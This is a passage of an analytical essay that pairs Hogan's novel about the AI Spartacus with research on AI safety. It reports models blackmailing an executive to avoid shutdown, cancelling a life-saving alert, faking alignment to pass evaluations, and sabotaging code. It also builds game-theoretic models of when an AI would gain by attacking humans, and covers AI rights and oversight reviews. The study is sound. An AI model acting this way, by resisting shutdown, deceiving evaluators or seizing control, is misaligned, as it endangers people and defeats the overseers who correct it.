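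The researchers ran versions of this scenario on sixteen models from five companies. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's own model, resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of trials. In a more extreme scenario, an executive was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would have brought help. Most of the models did so in at least some trials. This is about as close as any experiment has come to the situation on Janus, where a computer with a reason to avoid being switched off also controls the air.

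These models didn't need to discover that Johnson had a mind. Blackmail works only on someone who is afraid of something, and the models identified his fear and wrote a message to exploit it, as the con artist does. Any concern they had picked up from human writing was too weak to stop them.

The scenarios were contrived, and the researchers had deliberately left the models few other options. A model might also have guessed that Johnson was fictional, in which case blackmailing him would be no worse than writing fiction. To check this, the researchers sorted the trials by whether Claude Opus 4 stated in its reasoning that the situation was real or that it was in a test. It blackmailed him in about 55% of the trials where it said the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it said it was in a test. A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what it believes, but if the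 model had blackmailed Johnson only because nobody would get hurt, one would expect more blackmail in the trials it called tests, and there was much less.

Anthropic then looked for training that would change this. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares training a model on situations much like the test with training it on conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and asks the model for advice. In those conversations nobody threatens the model, and it has nothing to gain. About 3 million tokens of advice (a token is a word or part of a word) improved the model's conduct on the test as much as 85 million tokens of test-like situations. The advice also improved its results on separate assessments of its conduct, which the test-like training did not.

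The researchers also trained models on documents describing the character and values that Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. None of this material concerned blackmail, but it reduced misbehaviour on the blackmail test from 65% to 19%. The advantage lasted through further training by reinforcement, in which a model learns from rewards. Every Claude model Anthropic released between October 2025 and the May 2026 report scored zero on the test.

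This is good evidence that if a model already understands people, developers can train it to treat them better. It is weaker evidence for Hogan's ending, because the models understood people before this training and blackmailed them anyway. They improved when people gave them reasons and examples, and nobody on Janus did that for Spartacus.

A score of zero on one test is also weak evidence about how a model will behave in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing after training on similar invented scenarios, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike its training. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures by leading models acting on their own in simulated high-stakes work: sabotaging code, helping with fraud, mislabelling data and coaching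 whistleblowers. The coaching might have come from concern for somebody, so a model with some regard for people could still do things that its developers don't want.

Some training may change a model's behaviour only in situations like the ones it covers. A developer who has trained a model to spare Kyle Johnson therefore still has to find out whether it would spare someone in a situation nobody thought to include in the training.

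## Whether peace can hold between unequal powers

Reciprocity, which means treating others well on condition that they do the same, can keep the peace between parties who care nothing for each other. Two neighbours who dislike each other may still take turns clearing a shared drain, because each knows the other will stop as soon as he does. If Spartacus and the humans could reach such an arrangement, Spartacus wouldn't need to have any regard for them. Both sides would only have to expect that they would go on dealing with each other and that they would lose more by fighting than they could gain.

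### What a betrayal costs

Game theorists usually study this question with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both sides choose whether to keep the peace or attack. Each gets 3 points if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and its victim gets 0. In a single round, attacking scores higher whatever the other side does, so two selfish players both attack and get 1 each when they could have had 3.

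Repetition can change this. Suppose one betrayal ends cooperation for good. A machine that keeps the peace gets 3 in every round, while a machine that attacks gets 5 once and 1 in every round after that. Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the machine puts on the next round compared with this one. It reflects both the machine's patience and the chance that there will be a next round. Lasting peace is worth 3/(1 − *w*) and betrayal is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Peace is worth at least as much as betrayal when *w* is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5.

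This assumes that fighting hurts the machine as much as it hurts the humans. That may be roughly true when the war on Janus begins, but each time Spartacus learns to get round a power cut or defend a substation, fighting costs it less. If its payoff from fighting rises while everything else stays the same, it has to care more and more about the future for peace to pay:

| Machine's payoff from a round of fighting | Smallest weight on the next round at which peace pays |
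|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 or more | none |

At 3, the machine does as well in war as in peace, so the humans can't deter it by threatening to fight forever. They may want peace as much as before, but they no longer have a way to enforce it.

The calculation also assumes that the victim survives to fight back. The political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. However long they expect to share the town, neither can rely on the threat of retaliation, because the one who is shot won't be alive to retaliate. Spartacus could likewise kill the garrison before it could retaliate, by letting the air out of the inhabited sections. The only people who could then punish it would be outside the station, in the missile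 ships or in the room with the keys to Omega.

### Whether Spartacus knew about the bomb

The bomb, Omega, could deter Spartacus only if Spartacus knew about it, and readers' accounts of the novel don't settle whether it ever did. The planners told only two people aboard Janus, though Spartacus had drones all over the station and might have found the bomb. But the LibraryThing reader who gives the fullest account says the bomb was postponed because Spartacus came to see humans differently, not the other way round. In the manga, Dyer has less than half an hour to convince Spartacus that they must cooperate, and it is hard to see how he could explain the hurry without mentioning the bomb.

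Spartacus had other reasons to be afraid, including the missiles and Linsay's assault. Johnny's Goodreads review describes a frightened machine and a Cold War settlement, which fits an ending based on deterrence. That would be an achievement, since the Cold War powers avoided nuclear war for decades without liking each other. But deterrence lasts only as long as the threat does, and people who think the machine has become their friend may well remove the bomb.

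Spartacus might instead have stopped because it cared about the people it was killing, in which case removing the bomb would be safe. Or it might have decided to wait for a better moment. If it had realized that people who trusted it would repair its solar dishes, build it more drones and perhaps put a machine like it in charge of a planet, it would have had good reason to stop fighting and be pleasant. On the day of the ceasefire, nobody watching could tell which explanation was true.

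Asking Spartacus about its intentions wouldn't help much. Fearon shows why opponents learn so little from announcements that require no sacrifice. If the humans ease off whenever Spartacus professes friendship, it does best to profess friendship whether or not it is sincere, so they learn nothing from hearing it. A useful signal has to require a sacrifice that an insincere sender would refuse to make. Spartacus could, for example, let soldiers guard the switches to all its Super-Primaries. A machine planning another war would be very reluctant to do this, unless it had built spare processors somewhere the soldiers didn't know about.

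The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein describe a real case of feigned cooperation in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). Researchers at Anthropic produced a version of Claude with unwanted goals to see whether it would hide them during safety testing. It reasoned that it should "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed all its evaluations. The researchers had trained it to reason about deceiving them, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would think of this plan by itself. But the deception persisted through safety training, so good behaviour after such training doesn't prove that a model has given up such a plan.

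### Fearing the peace

Even if both sides want to avoid a war, they may fail to agree on peace when one of them expects to grow stronger. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. The rising side can promise to be generous later, but it can't bind itself to keep the promise once it is strong enough to demand more.

A simplified version of his model shows how bad this can be. Suppose people and a machine share control of a world that is worth 1 in each round, and the winner of a war would keep all of it forever. Both sides value each round at 0.9 times the one before, so permanent control is worth 10. People have a 70% chance of winning a war today but will have only a 20% chance after the machine's upgrade in the next round. They lose 1 by fighting, whether or not they win.

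If people fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1, or 6. If they wait, the machine can give them at most everything in this round, which is worth 1. After the upgrade, it only has to offer them what they could expect from a war they would probably lose, which is 0.2 × 10 − 1, or 1. That is worth 0.9 today, so waiting gets them 1.9 at best. They therefore fight, although both sides would do better if the machine could credibly promise people 65% of the world forever.

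In Fearon's account, the declining side attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept", not because it expects to be attacked. This can happen even if neither side misunderstands the other or is especially greedy. He thinks fear of Russia's growing strength made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, though he doubts it caused the war by itself.

Upgrading TITAN to a system like Spartacus would produce a much larger shift in power. On Janus, Spartacus controls one station, with armed ships outside and a bomb in the structure. A similar system on Earth would run the transport and industry that people would need to fight it, and they would have nowhere to evacuate to. It could demand better terms than Spartacus had accepted on Janus.

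In 1939 the Finns faced a small version of this choice when Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. Fearon writes that they refused largely because they couldn't trust him not to use the islands to press for more. The result was the Winter War, which he thinks both sides wanted to avoid.

A rising power can reduce the problem by giving up some of its new strength, as European states sometimes did when they let a rival gain territory to match their own. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) traces preventive wars and surprise attacks like the gunslingers' to the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. That suggests upgrading TITAN slowly, one industry at a time, while people keep the ability to reverse each step. But a machine that learns may grow stronger without anyone giving it anything, whereas land stays the same size after a treaty.

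Regard for people would solve the problem more completely, because a machine that cared about them wouldn't want to take advantage of them once it could. But people would still have to know that it cared before they gave up their means of resisting it.

### Trading with a machine

Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful about peace between selfish parties. They begin with a game in which humans and AI systems can attack or ignore each other, with payoffs a thousand times those above. The law treats an AI system as property, so its owner may switch it off or reprogram it if it turns out to have the wrong goals. A capable system would expect this and have a reason to strike first, which gives humans a reason to strike before it does. The threat of legal punishment adds no deterrence, because the system already expects its owner to destroy it.

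Janus begins with much the same relationship. According to the briefing chapter on Baen's site, the station models a future in which machines are slaves attending to nearly every human need. The planners name the computer Spartacus, after the leader of a Roman slave revolt, because the name seems appropriate, and nobody at the briefing objects.

Salib and Goldstein think a promise not to switch the machine off is a fragile basis for peace. In their example, humans keep making an AI system work for them but treat it well enough that its payoff is 1,500 for obeying, against 1,000 for fighting. The humans get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone, so neither side has a reason to change course. But if a successful attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such promise works. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and the humans need more than 3,000 to be satisfied with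 the arrangement, but the two sides have only 3,999 to divide.

People's promise to the machine is also hard to believe, because every improvement in its treatment leaves people worse off. If they expect the machine to grow stronger, they have a further reason to break their word while they still can. The settlement on Janus could easily be a deal of this kind, in which the humans agree not to cut Spartacus's power and Spartacus agrees to stop killing them.

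Salib and Goldstein would instead give advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. A contract in which humans and AIs agreed not to destroy each other would be useless, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. They have ordinary deals in mind, such as people providing computing power for an AI's own projects in return for a cure for a cancer. Each deal leaves both sides a little better off, and over time the trade should become worth more than anything either could seize.

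This partly solves the gunslingers' problem, because killing a trading partner ends the trade even though the victim can't retaliate. In the repeated game, suppose trade raises the value of peace from 3 to 4. A machine that gets 1 from fighting now keeps the peace if it gives the next round a weight of at least 0.25, down from 0.5. For a machine that gets 3 from fighting, no weight was enough before, but 0.5 is enough now.

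All this depends on people having something the machine wants to buy. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of moderate power, and accept that a system that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from it. But they think AIs may need people for longer than it seems. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still does better to operate and leave the typing to him, and an AI that outdid people at everything might likewise save its time for its most valuable work and leave other work to people. Spartacus, though, has factories and drones, so it could build cheap machines to do that other work. As far as anyone knows, it wants only to keep running, so Earth could sell it spare parts but probably little else.

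Another worry is that AIs would spend their earnings on becoming more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI with property has something to lose, so courts could deter it with fines, as they deter companies. That works while people are strong enough to collect the fines. After a large enough shift in power, the AI might still want to trade but could set the price. Trade would give it a reason to keep people alive but not much reason to pay them well, and people would have reason to fear the same kind of peace as in Fearon's model.

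### Who won the test

Under the test's rule, the humans lost and must not risk a machine like Spartacus on Earth. If Omega was about to go off, either the manual power switches hadn't worked or nobody could reach them. When the officers discuss this situation in the briefing scene on Baen's site, one of them says, "We lose," and Linsay agrees.

The planners on Janus set out to establish whether people could control a machine like Spartacus, and they found that they couldn't. Spartacus's change of mind doesn't reverse that result. If a burglar breaks into a bank's new vault and leaves without taking anything, the bank still needs a better vault. The novel offers the machine's goodwill in place of human control and promises a brighter future.

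Hogan's defenders could say that the rule was too narrow. Krantz thought it very unlikely that Spartacus would ever see people as an adversary, and his plan made no provision for a machine that beat them and then made peace. It would be foolish to ignore an important discovery because nobody had planned for it. Spartacus's restraint is also more impressive if it could have gone on to win, since a beaten machine would have had to stop anyway, though how impressive depends on whether Spartacus knew about the bomb.

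Still, people set a rule in advance because they may not judge well afterwards. The survivors on Janus have just escaped a nuclear explosion because their enemy changed its mind. They would find it very hard to conclude, as they had agreed to, that nobody should ever build another machine like it.

### One good run

The experiment's firmest result is that the safeguards can fail, because a single failure proves it. The peaceful ending shows only that a machine like Spartacus can make peace, and it could have happened even if such machines did so only one time in five. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in a hundred would go on fighting, the planners would need about 300 consecutive tests that ended in peace, each with its own station and garrison. According to the summary on Daily Kos, the novel itself presents its happy ending as nearly impossible. If so, a second run would probably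 go worse.

More runs of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter either, because a machine that was waiting for control of a planet would make peace on Janus every time. The planners would have to find out what the machine did when it believed it could win safely, and they could hardly arrange that without deceiving it or putting people in real danger.

Developers of real systems also have to judge what good behaviour so far implies about later models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judged that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means having aims that differ from what people intend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined this argument that October in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk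 was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without tests of their own.

Krantz also relied on a system's capabilities being limited when he told the officers that a few thousand people could take it apart faster than drones could repair it. He may have been right at the time, but Spartacus kept learning. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own assessment that "capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale".

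In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. The more of that work models can do, the sooner their successors may outgrow the limits that made METR think the risk was low.
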